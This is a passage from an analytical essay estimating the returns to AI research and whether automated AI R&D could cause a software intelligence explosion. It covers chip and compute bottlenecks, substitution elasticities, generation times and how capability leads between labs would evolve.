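The economists take *r* to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and chips have all roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, where each additional point requires algorithms about 15 percent better. If *r* is 1, research effort must also rise by about 15 percent per point for the loop to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 percent more productive.

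The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive in 2026. Studies in early 2025, when models scored 16 points lower, found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which makes *m* about 0.56. On these numbers *s* is negative, and if two labs were growing only through this loop, the ratio between them would be shrinking. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

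This conclusion could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high, and it covers only engineers' tasks, which are just part of research. But the 9 percent is an average over a period in which the benefit was growing. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17 percent per point, above the threshold. The conclusion depends just as much on the value of *r*. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would raise *r* to 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7 percent. But research effort may also have grown faster than assumed. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose and meant to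 be a first draft", and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even a real acceleration might be brief. Suppose that training a model involves two processes of equal cost, and that AI can improve only one of them. A leader that makes this process a hundred times cheaper, while its rival makes no improvement, cuts its total cost by a factor of only 1.98. AI might also get better at optimising algorithms, where it can check results quickly, without getting much better at most other work. The ratio between the leader and its rival would then grow far more in software than in anything the leader could sell.

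### Loops that run through chips and the economy

The growth equation so far treats chips as fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds the rest of the economy. In its model, AI labour helps to improve software, chips and technology in general. It also produces goods and services, whose sale pays for more chips. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

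The headline result is that AI would need to perform only 13 percent of tasks, if the share were the same in every sector. A stripped-down version shows why the figure is so low. The amount of AI labour is the software level times the performance of each chip times the number of chips. Let AI perform a share *f* of all tasks, and suppose the amount of AI labour rises by 1 percent. Research effort in each field then rises by *f* percent, which raises the field's technology by *f* times its own *r*. Output rises too, and with it the number of chips that people can afford. Growth accelerates if the combined effect is a rise in AI labour of more than 1 percent:

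f × (r for software + r for chips + 1 + r for general research ÷ labour's share of income) > 1

The 1 is the direct effect of AI workers on output, and dividing by labour's share accounts for extra output being reinvested in ordinary machines and buildings. With round values of 1 for software, 5 for chips, one third for general research and 0.6 for labour's share, the bracket is about 7.6, so *f* has to exceed 13 percent.

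Most of that total comes from chips, where returns to research have been unusually high. With these round values, automating a task in chip research does five times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the ratio at about ten in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. They also report that automating 8 percent of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

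Their simulation also has a more lopsided case, in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks everywhere else. Output then becomes infinite within six years. In the simplified version, software contributes 1 to the sum, which only just reaches the threshold, and the other sectors add about 0.33, so a little automation outside software is enough to push the total above it. Just above the threshold, though, growth can take many decades to accelerate noticeably.

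The 13 percent threshold depends on the Cobb–Douglas form. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that if tasks are hard to substitute for one another, adding many AI workers lowers the value of each additional one, and growth tails off. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues call this endogenous dampening and accept that such bottlenecks are important, but they reply that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset them. That may well be right, but the outcome then depends on how quickly automation spreads from one task to the next, so it would not be enough for statisticians to watch for the 13 percent threshold. The calibration contains no estimate of how quickly automation spreads.

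### Private loops and shared loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill add up the *r* values of the loops in much the same way. Leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation, they put the chance of accelerating progress at about 50 percent with the software loop alone, 75 percent with chip design as well, and 90 percent with chip production too. Accelerating progress does not necessarily mean that a leader pulls away, because a loop may speed up both developers.

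Suppose two labs do fully automated research with equal numbers of chips, and let *Z* be the performance of the chips, which both buy from the same manufacturers. Each lab's growth rate is k Z^a S^(a−b), so the ratio between them changes at

d(ln R)/dt = k Z^a (S₁^(a−b) − S₂^(a−b))

Better chips make the ratio change faster, but whether it widens or shrinks still depends only on the software loop, specifically on whether *a* is larger than *b*. When the leader reaches a given software level, the ratio is the same as it would have been with worse chips, but the leader gets there sooner and the time lag is shorter. If better chips make research ten times as fast, a six-month lag becomes about 18 days.

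An economy can therefore accelerate while the leads within it shrink. If *r* for software were 0.8 and the other round values stayed the same, full automation of software research and 5 percent elsewhere would give a sum of 1.13, enough for explosive growth. But the software loop would be too weak to sustain itself, and two labs with equal chips would converge.

The number of chips each lab owns is a different matter, because a chip in one lab's data centre is not in the other's. With fully automated research and *r* below 1, a lasting advantage in chips produces a software lead that tends to

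R = (C₁/C₂)^(r/(1−r))

where C₁ and C₂ are the two labs' stocks of chips. At r = 0.8, twice the chips would eventually mean sixteen times the software level, though slowly. If the labs start level, *b* is 0.5 and the follower's software is improving threefold a year, the ratio is about 3 after five years. At r = 1 or above it has no upper limit in the equation.

The economic loop can also run inside one company. Cunningham and colleagues point out that output in their model can stand for a firm's revenue as well as for national income. A better AI model earns more revenue, which the firm can spend on chips and data for the next one. The firm can benefit from this loop without transforming the economy, though the loop works best while the firm is too small to affect the price of chips. When supply is tight, the leader's purchases also leave fewer chips for the follower, an effect that neither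 equation includes.

Whether a loop is private also depends on who the actors are. Two American labs that buy the same chips share the chip loop, but a country that makes advanced chips and refuses to sell them to a rival keeps that loop to itself. A growing world economy raises the budgets of many labs at once, while a bloc that trades mainly with itself keeps more of its own growth.

Algorithms inside a lab look like the clearest case of a private loop, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that small gaps in technical skill could open into large gaps in capability and power. Their models contain only one developer, so this is a conjecture about leads and not a result. It also assumes that each lab does its research with its own models. AI companies sell access to their models, and a follower that can rent the leader's best model for its own research has the same AI labour per chip as the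 leader. It also has the easier ideas still ahead of it. With equal chips, the ratio then changes at

d(ln R)/dt = k S₁^a (S₁^(−b) − S₂^(−b))

which is negative whenever the leader is ahead, however high *r* is. For the software loop to favour the leader, it has to keep its best models back. If the models it uses internally are always twice as good for research as the ones it sells, and *r* is 1.2, its lead settles at 2.3, just as it would if the leader had twice the human staff and neither lab used AI.

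## Estimating the returns to research

If AI did all the research and two labs had equal chips, the leading lab would widen its lead only if *r* were above 1. Nobody can observe *r* directly, so economists infer it from a technology's history by comparing how much research went in with how much the technology improved.

### From two records to one number

The method needs one series for research input and another for efficiency. The analyst adds up the input from the beginning of the field, then counts how many times that total and efficiency each doubled over the same period. Dividing the doublings of efficiency by the doublings of total input gives *r*.

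Suppose researchers had put 1,000 person-years into a field by 2015 and 8,000 by 2025. The total doubled three times. Over the same decade, the computing needed for a fixed task fell 16-fold, which is four doublings of efficiency, so *r* is 4/3, or about 1.3. Now suppose the analyst missed 1,000 person-years of useful work that a neighbouring field did before 2015. The true total grew from 2,000 to 9,000, which is about 2.2 doublings, so *r* rises to about 1.8.

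When efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input, because a steadily growing input and its running total grow at the same rate. If staff double every year and efficiency triples, *r* is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, consider this ratio good enough only for rough estimates. When the record is long and detailed, they prefer to fit a statistical model that allows for random fluctuations and sudden jumps. When data are scarce, they use Bayesian inference, which starts from a wide range of plausible values and narrows it as far as the data allow. Neither method can make up for poor data. They often found that no available measure of research input fitted a technology's history significantly better than the assumption that research has no effect.

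### The economy, chips and chess

The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). For the United States as a whole, they measured research input as spending on research and other intellectual property, divided by the earnings of highly educated workers. This input has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 percent a year. They measured output as total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. On these data *r* is about 0.32. Erdil and colleagues repeated the exercise and got 0.25.

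Research returns are much higher for computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year for nearly half a century, while the research needed to keep up that pace grew by about 6.8 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 5. Without copying, twice a rival's research effort would sustain a lead of only 1.25 to 1 in general productivity, but more than 30 to 1 in chip density.

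The paper's headline finding for chips is that doubling their density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This shows that *b* is positive, but not how much progress each doubling of research brings. The finding is compatible with an *r* of 5, although readers sometimes take the paper's title as evidence that *r* is low.

Neither case is much like AI software. Erdil and colleagues looked for closer ones, and their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how many rating points each improvement adds. The economists converted these points into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. They measured research input by the number of tests the project ran on proposed changes. This gave an *r* of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which leaves roughly a one-in-eight chance that the true value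 is above 1.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises this work and gives the chess estimate the most weight. I would be cautious about

 reading it straight across to AI, though, because it counts experiments as the input, while most estimates for AI count people.

### Estimates for AI software

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the authors publishing in the field. Two were classic computing problems, linear programming and SAT solving (checking whether a logical formula can be true). The other two were computer vision and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The median *r* was above 1 for all four, but the data could not rule out a value below 1 for any of them. Each estimate comes from updating a broad prior on a single data point.

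Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the same approach to vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Only the language-model interval lies entirely above 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, compared how fast software efficiency doubles with how fast research input grows in several fields, and estimated a range of 1 to 4. They define software progress to include new abilities as well as doing the same things with less compute. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, took a central value of 1.2 from the vision data.

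*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate. Most earlier work measured the fall in the computing needed to train a model. Tadepalli gives most weight to the fall in the computing needed to run one, since that determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. Efficiency grows at 0.92 a year in logarithmic units and staff at the leading labs at 0.86, so *r*, the ratio of the two, is 1.07.

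| Source | Field | Central *r* | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | US economy | 0.32 | not given |
| Bloom and colleagues | Chip density | about 5 | not given |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
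| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | not given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The central values for AI cluster between 1 and 2, but this agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the estimates share much of their evidence. For example, Epoch AI's vision estimate is based on a finding that the computing needed to classify images halves every nine months, and Tadepalli's average also includes that finding.

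The separate estimates of *a* and *b* are less reliable than their ratio. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and got an *a* of 1.40 and a *b* of 1.01. Taken literally, an *a* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers never got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call exponents of this size unrealistic and hope the ratio is more reliable.

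The problem affects estimates of how quickly research would accelerate. With these values, Chan and colleagues calculate that fully automated research would become ten times faster in about a year and a half, if no other bottleneck appeared. If *r* stays the same but *a* is 0.6, the same speed-up takes about three years and requires software to improve nearly 900,000-fold, compared with about 370-fold in their version. Software could easily reach its limit somewhere between those two figures.

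### Who counts as a researcher

Any count of researchers depends on who is considered part of the field. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, which pass information past a network's layers and owe much to work on computer vision. Counting only language researchers leaves out the people who did that work, while counting everyone in AI includes many who contributed nothing to language models.

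Narrow counts usually grow faster because they start from a smaller base, and a faster-growing input means a lower *r*. Staff at the leading labs have been growing about 2.4-fold a year, but Tadepalli also cites growth of 23 percent a year for research and engineering staff across the whole sector. Dividing the same efficiency growth by the sector's figure would raise *r* from 1.07 to more than 4. The true value is presumably between the two, since labs use outside ideas but do much of the work at the largest scale themselves.

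Bloom and colleagues ran into this problem too. They wanted to include the falling price of light, which is very well documented, but the research behind it ranged from electric generators to fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, so they gave up on building a data series for research input. Their published cases are therefore the ones with usable data, which may not be typical.

Counting people also leaves out the computing that researchers use for experiments. Ho and Whitfill included it for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, estimating that about two thirds of research spending went on computing, which grew 3.7-fold a year, and one third on staff, which grew 2.3-fold. Weighting the two by these shares gives input growth of 1.15 a year in logarithmic units. Efficiency grew at about 1.1, so *r* is just below 1. This is the return to expanding staff and computing together. The return to extra researchers alone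 would be lower, by an amount that depends on how well labour can replace computing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got opposite answers on this from two versions of their model.

### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of efficiency growth disagree even more. A common starting point for language models is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the computing needed to train a model to a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives efficiency growth of two- to sixfold a year, roughly the same interval.

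*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a later method, which combines models' estimated capabilities with their release dates and training compute. Its central estimate is a sixfold improvement a year, but the results for three model families range from no improvement to 50-fold. Using only the models with the best algorithms of their time gives a ninefold improvement, with a range of three- to 40-fold.

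The next table converts several estimates of the pace into values of *r*. The first column of results treats lab staff as the only input, as Tadepalli does. The second uses Ho and Whitfill's mixture of staff and computing.

| Measure of efficiency | Gain per year | *r*, staff only | *r*, staff and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training gains that work at every scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Training at small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.5 | 0.4 |
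| Training at the largest scale | 2.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Training, 2012–2023 average | 2.7-fold | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Running a model at a fixed science score | 3.2-fold | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Training, from capability scores | 6-fold | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Training, best algorithms only | 9-fold | 2.6 | 1.9 |

The figures in the first and fourth rows are averages over roughly a decade, most of it before the labs' recent burst of hiring, so dividing them by recent staff growth probably makes *r* too low. The figure for running a model fits the question best, but it comes from the prices of a small set of open-weight models between April 2024 and November 2025.

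Estimates based on raw prices would be far higher. The price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level. But much of that fall reflects cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and developers spending more on training to make models cheaper to run, rather than discoveries that an automated researcher could keep making on a fixed stock of chips.

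Tadepalli's central value is a weighted average of four of these measures, with half the weight on the cost of running a model. The lowest measure, from training gains that work at every scale, gets only one sixth of the weight. Dropping that measure and dividing its weight between the other two training measures would raise *r* from 1.07 to 1.24. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, more than learning everything else in the model combined.

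### Gains that depend on scale

The first row of the table is so low because many improvements help only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) breaks down a decade of progress using experiments that compared models with and without particular innovations. At the computing budgets of 2023, the total gain was about 3,360-fold. Switching from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to Transformers, the design behind today's language models, contributed a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7, and all the improvements that worked equally well at any scale together contributed a factor of only 2.6.

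One change of architecture supplied 72 percent of the decade's progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, which makes the smooth yearly averages look doubtful. Nobody knows whether another change of that size is available, or how much research it would take to find it.

Part of the measured progress depended on training runs getting bigger. Labs' computing and research staff grew together, so their effects are hard to separate in historical data, and Chan and colleagues expect this to bias estimates of *r* upwards. In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips stays fixed, so discoveries that need ever larger training runs would stop producing gains.

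Cunningham and colleagues model the extreme case, in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute. Beyond that limit, further discoveries don't help until the lab gets more chips. But they point out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected larger runs. If the stock of chips were fixed, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small runs. The historical *r* would then underestimate the returns to research when compute is fixed.

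Scale dependence favours the developer with more chips. If two labs make the same discovery, the one with larger training runs gains more from it.

### From human research to automated research

Even a perfect estimate of past returns would describe human researchers whose numbers grew over years. Economists developed the equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply the amount of research many times within a few years, and Trammell's objection about sequential work would apply fully.

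The other difficulty is that the equation measures research by quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Ho and Whitfill doubt this, because even unlimited copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would contribute very little to research. If smarter models are worth more than the equation assumes, the effective *r* is higher. Existing estimates also tend to leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise *r* too.

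Cheaper researchers, however, don't help with tasks that AI can't do, so Tadepalli's model adds a second condition, that the share of research tasks that still needs people must shrink fast enough. Tadepalli estimates the returns for this condition, the capability returns, at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate relies on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and on an assumption about how research work divides between short and long tasks. An explosion requires both the efficiency returns and the capability returns to exceed 1. The efficiency returns do so in 56 percent of simulations, the capability returns in 85 percent, and both together in 49 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability, because it describes the spread of the published inputs and leaves out any shortage of computing for experiments.

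### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think further statistical work on the existing records would add little, and they propose experiments instead. One would measure how much better training data and better algorithms each contribute, by changing one while holding the other fixed. If most progress came from data, automated researchers might make less progress than the efficiency figures suggest.

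A second experiment would randomly assign computing budgets to researchers and compare how much they discover. A third would test whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, a lab could make progress without many expensive experiments, and past growth in computing would matter less to the estimate of *r*. Few organisations can afford this third experiment, because checking that a method works at the largest scale takes a training run of that size.

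Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, in which labs vary the amount of AI labour on a project instead of the number of people. An even cheaper option is for labs to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Labs could also publish figures they already have. Outsiders have almost no data on how much labs spend running AI systems for their own research, although that spending is now part of the research input.

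These experiments would be more useful for estimating *a* than *b*. Varying a team's size for a few months can show how much researchers duplicate each other's work. Measuring how quickly ideas run out requires following a field until the easy ones are gone, and a short experiment may end before then.

### The range to carry forward

Work from 2026 has slightly lowered the central estimate of *r*, but the value remains uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use about 1 and Tadepalli 1.07, compared with Ho and Whitfill's 1.2 to 1.9. Most of the difference comes from measuring research input by lab staff, which has grown faster than published research. However, the newer estimates of algorithmic progress, at six- to ninefold a year, point to an *r* of about 2 if lab staff are the right measure of input.

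A reasonable central estimate is between 1 and 1.2, with a plausible range from about 0.5 to 2.5. That range describes research done while computing was growing quickly, so the lower half deserves more weight for a lab with a fixed stock of chips. If two labs still depend on human researchers and one has twice as many, the range implies that the larger lab's software lead will settle between 1.4 to 1 and 5.7 to 1. Once AI does all the research, the range is too wide to show whether the lead would grow or shrink.

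## Allowing for limited compute and slow experiments

A lab with a fixed stock of chips could run more AI researchers whenever its software improved, but the researchers would still have to test their ideas. Testing an AI algorithm usually means training a model with it, which takes computing power and time. If a thousand researchers can run only as many experiments as a hundred used to, they may not discover much more.

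### Trading researchers for experiments

Let *C* be the compute that a lab spends on experiments. The growth equation becomes

dS/dt = k F(C, L)^a S^(1−b)

where *F* is research effort, which combines compute and labour. How much extra labour adds to *F* depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. In a bakery whose ovens already run day and night, extra bakers produce no extra bread, so σ between bakers and ovens is zero. On a fruit farm, people can do the work of a missing harvesting machine, so σ is high.

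Economists define σ as the percentage by which a cost-conscious lab increases its compute per researcher when researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. If relative pay doubles, a lab with a σ of 1 (the Cobb–Douglas case from before) doubles its compute per researcher. A lab with a σ of 2 quadruples it, and one with a σ of 0.5 raises it by only 41 percent.

The usual formula with a constant σ is

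F = (γC^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

where γ is the weight on compute. The table gives both inputs equal weight, starts each at 1, and multiplies labour while compute stays the same.

| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
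| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |

Any σ below 1 caps research effort. When σ is 0.5, unlimited labour only doubles effort, but when σ is 0.9, the cap is so high that a lab might run out of discoverable ideas before reaching it.

If σ is above 1, research effort eventually rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers. The feedback exponent is then *a* − *b*, as before, and growth accelerates if *r* is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, growth accelerates only if *r* multiplied by labour's weight is above 1. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula of this kind from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, with weights of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute, so *r* would have to be above 1.8. Of the measures of algorithmic progress in the previous section, only the highest, a ninefold gain per year, implies an *r* that large when research input includes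 compute.

If σ is below 1, effort levels off and *s* falls to −b. An explosion would then require *b* to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because it would mean that a human staff of constant size could also cause an explosion.

With σ at 0.9, equal weights and an unusually high *r* of 2.5, a lab's growth would accelerate until it had about 38 times its original labour, then slow down. The ratio between two labs with equal chips would grow during the acceleration and start to shrink soon after it ended.

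### Chips against a head start

Suppose that compute has become the bottleneck for both labs and that each has more AI researchers than it can use. Research effort is then proportional to compute, and the ratio lead tends to

R = (C₁/C₂)^r

which has the same form as the earlier result for human staff. If *r* is 1.2, twice the compute gives a lasting software lead of 2.3 to 1. The starting levels don't appear in the formula, so a head start eventually stops mattering.

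An initial software lead can stop mattering quite soon. Suppose the leader has twice the follower's software level but half its compute, with *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.5. If the leader's software initially improves threefold a year, the follower's software catches up after about one year. After five years, the follower's software level is 1.7 times the leader's.

Even when AI researchers can fully replace experiments, a head start has to be large to make up for a shortage of chips. In that case the leader stays ahead only if

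S₁/S₂ > (C₂/C₁)^(r/(r−1))

When *r* is 1.2, the exponent is 6, so a leader with half the follower's chips would need software 64 times as good. When *r* is 2, it would need software four times as good. If compute is a bottleneck, no head start can hold off a follower with more chips forever.

Labs' shares of compute are also changing. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If their research compute grew at the same rates and was the bottleneck, an *r* of 1.2 would eventually move the software ratio by about 41 percent a year in Anthropic's favour. But the spending figures include the cost of serving customers, so the labs' shares of research compute could be changing differently.

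### Evidence from four labs

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one lab in one year. Their method assumes that a lab buys the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do, so they can infer σ from how the mix changes when relative prices change.

The first estimate measured compute in raw operations. The price of an operation fell steeply relative to pay, and compute per employee rose by 2.58 percent for every 1 percent fall in that relative price. A σ of 2.58 means researchers can substitute for compute quite easily.

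They then counted only experiments close in size to the lab's best model. This is reasonable if a lab needs to know whether an idea works in the large model it is about to build, because the same number of operations allows fewer such tests as models grow. This gave a σ of −0.10. σ can't be negative in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is the bakery case.

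The two estimates conflict because they measure the price of compute differently. Labs shifted their spending from pay towards compute. Raw operations got cheaper, so by that measure the labs seem to have been replacing people with cheaper compute. Frontier-sized experiments got more expensive faster than pay did, so by that measure the labs seem to have been paying more for something they couldn't do without. Sampling error doesn't explain the conflict, because the estimates are clearly on opposite sides of 1 even with standard errors of 0.66 and 0.42, which allow for guesswork in the data.

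Both versions are hard to trust. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio from a 2024 press report about OpenAI. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, and they warn that the estimate based on those experiments could be badly wrong. The raw version uses better data, but if it described research correctly, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed σ. It dropped from 2.58 to about zero.

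The data also do not distinguish between more and less capable researchers. A lab could not hire people who thought a hundred times faster or had much better judgement about which experiments to run, so its past spending is weak evidence of how well such researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

### Getting more from each experiment

One reply to the bottleneck argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes ten times as efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many AI researchers and ten times as many experiments of a given kind. Research labour and experiments then grow together, so it no longer matters whether one can replace the other. The threshold returns to an *r* of 1, where *r* is the return to expanding labour and compute together.

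This reply works only if the efficiency of experiments keeps up with improvements in software. If each 1 percent improvement in software allows only half a percent more experiments, and σ is below 1, the slower input eventually determines the rate of progress, and *r* has to exceed 2.

The reply also fails if the lab uses every gain in efficiency to build a stronger model with the same number of operations. A frontier-sized experiment then takes as much compute as before. To run more experiments on its chips, the lab has to stop enlarging its models for a while and train equally capable ones with less compute.

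Anthropic may have done something similar. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He credited rapid algorithmic progress, but in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he also described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

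These statements are compatible if a lab needs most of its compute for things other than the final training run. If training runs stay modest while the stock of chips grows several-fold a year, the lab can run more experiments at full size, and the fixed one-third ratio in Whitfill and Wu's data no longer holds. Kaplan's account is good evidence against judging a lab by the size of its largest training run, but much weaker evidence that algorithms could keep improving on a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic made its discoveries while its compute was growing quickly.

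Another reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at one thousandth of full size accurately predicted the full-size result, a lab could run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu include this multiplier in their model and point out that a constant value, however large, doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To change it, the multiplier would have to keep rising, which could happen if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting large results from small ones.

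Josephson's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a crux of the debate. The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts it at about sixfold in training runs of 10^15 operations, 28-fold at 10^17, and an extrapolated 91-fold at the scale of the Transformer's introduction in 2017. A researcher with only tiny models would have discovered that the Transformer was better, but not how large its advantage would be at larger scales.

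A lab relying on small tests would also discard improvements that help only in large models. The same improvements make past estimates of *r* too high for a lab with fixed compute. However, Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the error to be small.

Davidson illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A lab trains a model in 2026 with three times the compute it used in 2025. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 3.3 times as much compute as the new model to match it. With only the 2025 amount of compute, the gain from the 2026 algorithms is 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks labs probably measure progress every few months, so compute grows less between measurements and the error is smaller. But even a moderate error could matter. On the invented numbers, the correction lowers *r* by about a quarter, which would take a central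 estimate of 1.2 down to 0.9.

### The time needed for one round of feedback

Experiments also take time, however many chips a lab has. The growth equations leave out this delay, so every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a lab has to design a model, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of this cycle the "generation time".

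With a fixed generation time, growth can't reach infinity at a finite date, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. Fitting infinitely many rounds into a finite period requires them to shorten towards zero fast enough that their total length stays finite. Halving the length each round is fast enough, but rounds of one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on are not, because their total length grows without limit.

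The size of the improvement in each round hardly matters for this result. Adding a single unit per round is enough to reach infinity in finite time if the rounds shorten fast enough, but otherwise even very large gains in every round are not enough.

Under the hyperbolic equation dx/dt = x², a level that starts at 1 becomes infinite after one year if growth is continuous. If a developer instead gains x² only once a year, when it finishes training a new system, its level is 2 after one year and 6, 42 and 1,806 in the following years.

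With a fixed training time, growth therefore no longer reaches infinity at a finite date, but the lead can still widen. In this example, the leader is ahead of a follower one year behind by a factor of 2 after the leader's first year, then by factors of 3, 7 and 43. The time lag stays at one year, as it did in the continuous equations.

If each round instead multiplies the level by a constant factor, the ratio depends on how many rounds fit into the lag. Suppose each round doubles the level and the follower is six months behind. With six-month rounds the ratio is 2, and with one-month rounds it is 64. If rounds can't get shorter than one month, the ratio stays at 64.

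Ord thinks such a minimum is likely and constant proportional gains are quite plausible. On this view, progress would start exponential at the pace of human research and accelerate as AI shortened the rounds. It would then become exponential again at a much faster pace, and level off near a ceiling. With a constant time lag, the ratio lead would widen only during the acceleration and would shrink as the leader approached the ceiling.

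The minimum depends on which loop produces the improvements. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. Improvements to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, take months to have an effect, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades. Ord expects the very fast loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model doesn't change.

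Some loops of intermediate length have produced substantial gains. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining results, according to Radar Digital, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. The later gains came from reinforcement learning, which a lab can repeat without pretraining a new model. The time between major pretraining runs is therefore a poor guide to how short a useful round of improvement can be.

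Two labs may also have different generation times. If each round doubles the level, a leader with three-month rounds improves 16-fold a year and a follower with four-month rounds improves eightfold. The ratio of their levels doubles every year, and the time lag between them grows. A lab with more chips could have shorter rounds, because spreading a training run over more chips can shorten it, up to a point.

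Ord suggests requiring leading labs to report their generation times. Without them, an outsider could easily misread a lead, because progress in steps makes the ratio between labs' levels fluctuate. If two labs each double their level every six months and one is three months behind, the ratio alternates between 2 and 1 every three months. Someone comparing their latest models when the ratio is 1 could conclude that the follower had caught up, even though it was still three months behind.

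## Checking whether progress is already accelerating

The estimates of *r* don't settle whether fully automated research would speed up or slow down. But AI systems already do much of the work at the leading labs, so if the feedback loop is strong, their models should be starting to improve faster. By most measures the pace has risen, but that alone doesn't mean it will keep rising.

### A single step or a continuing rise

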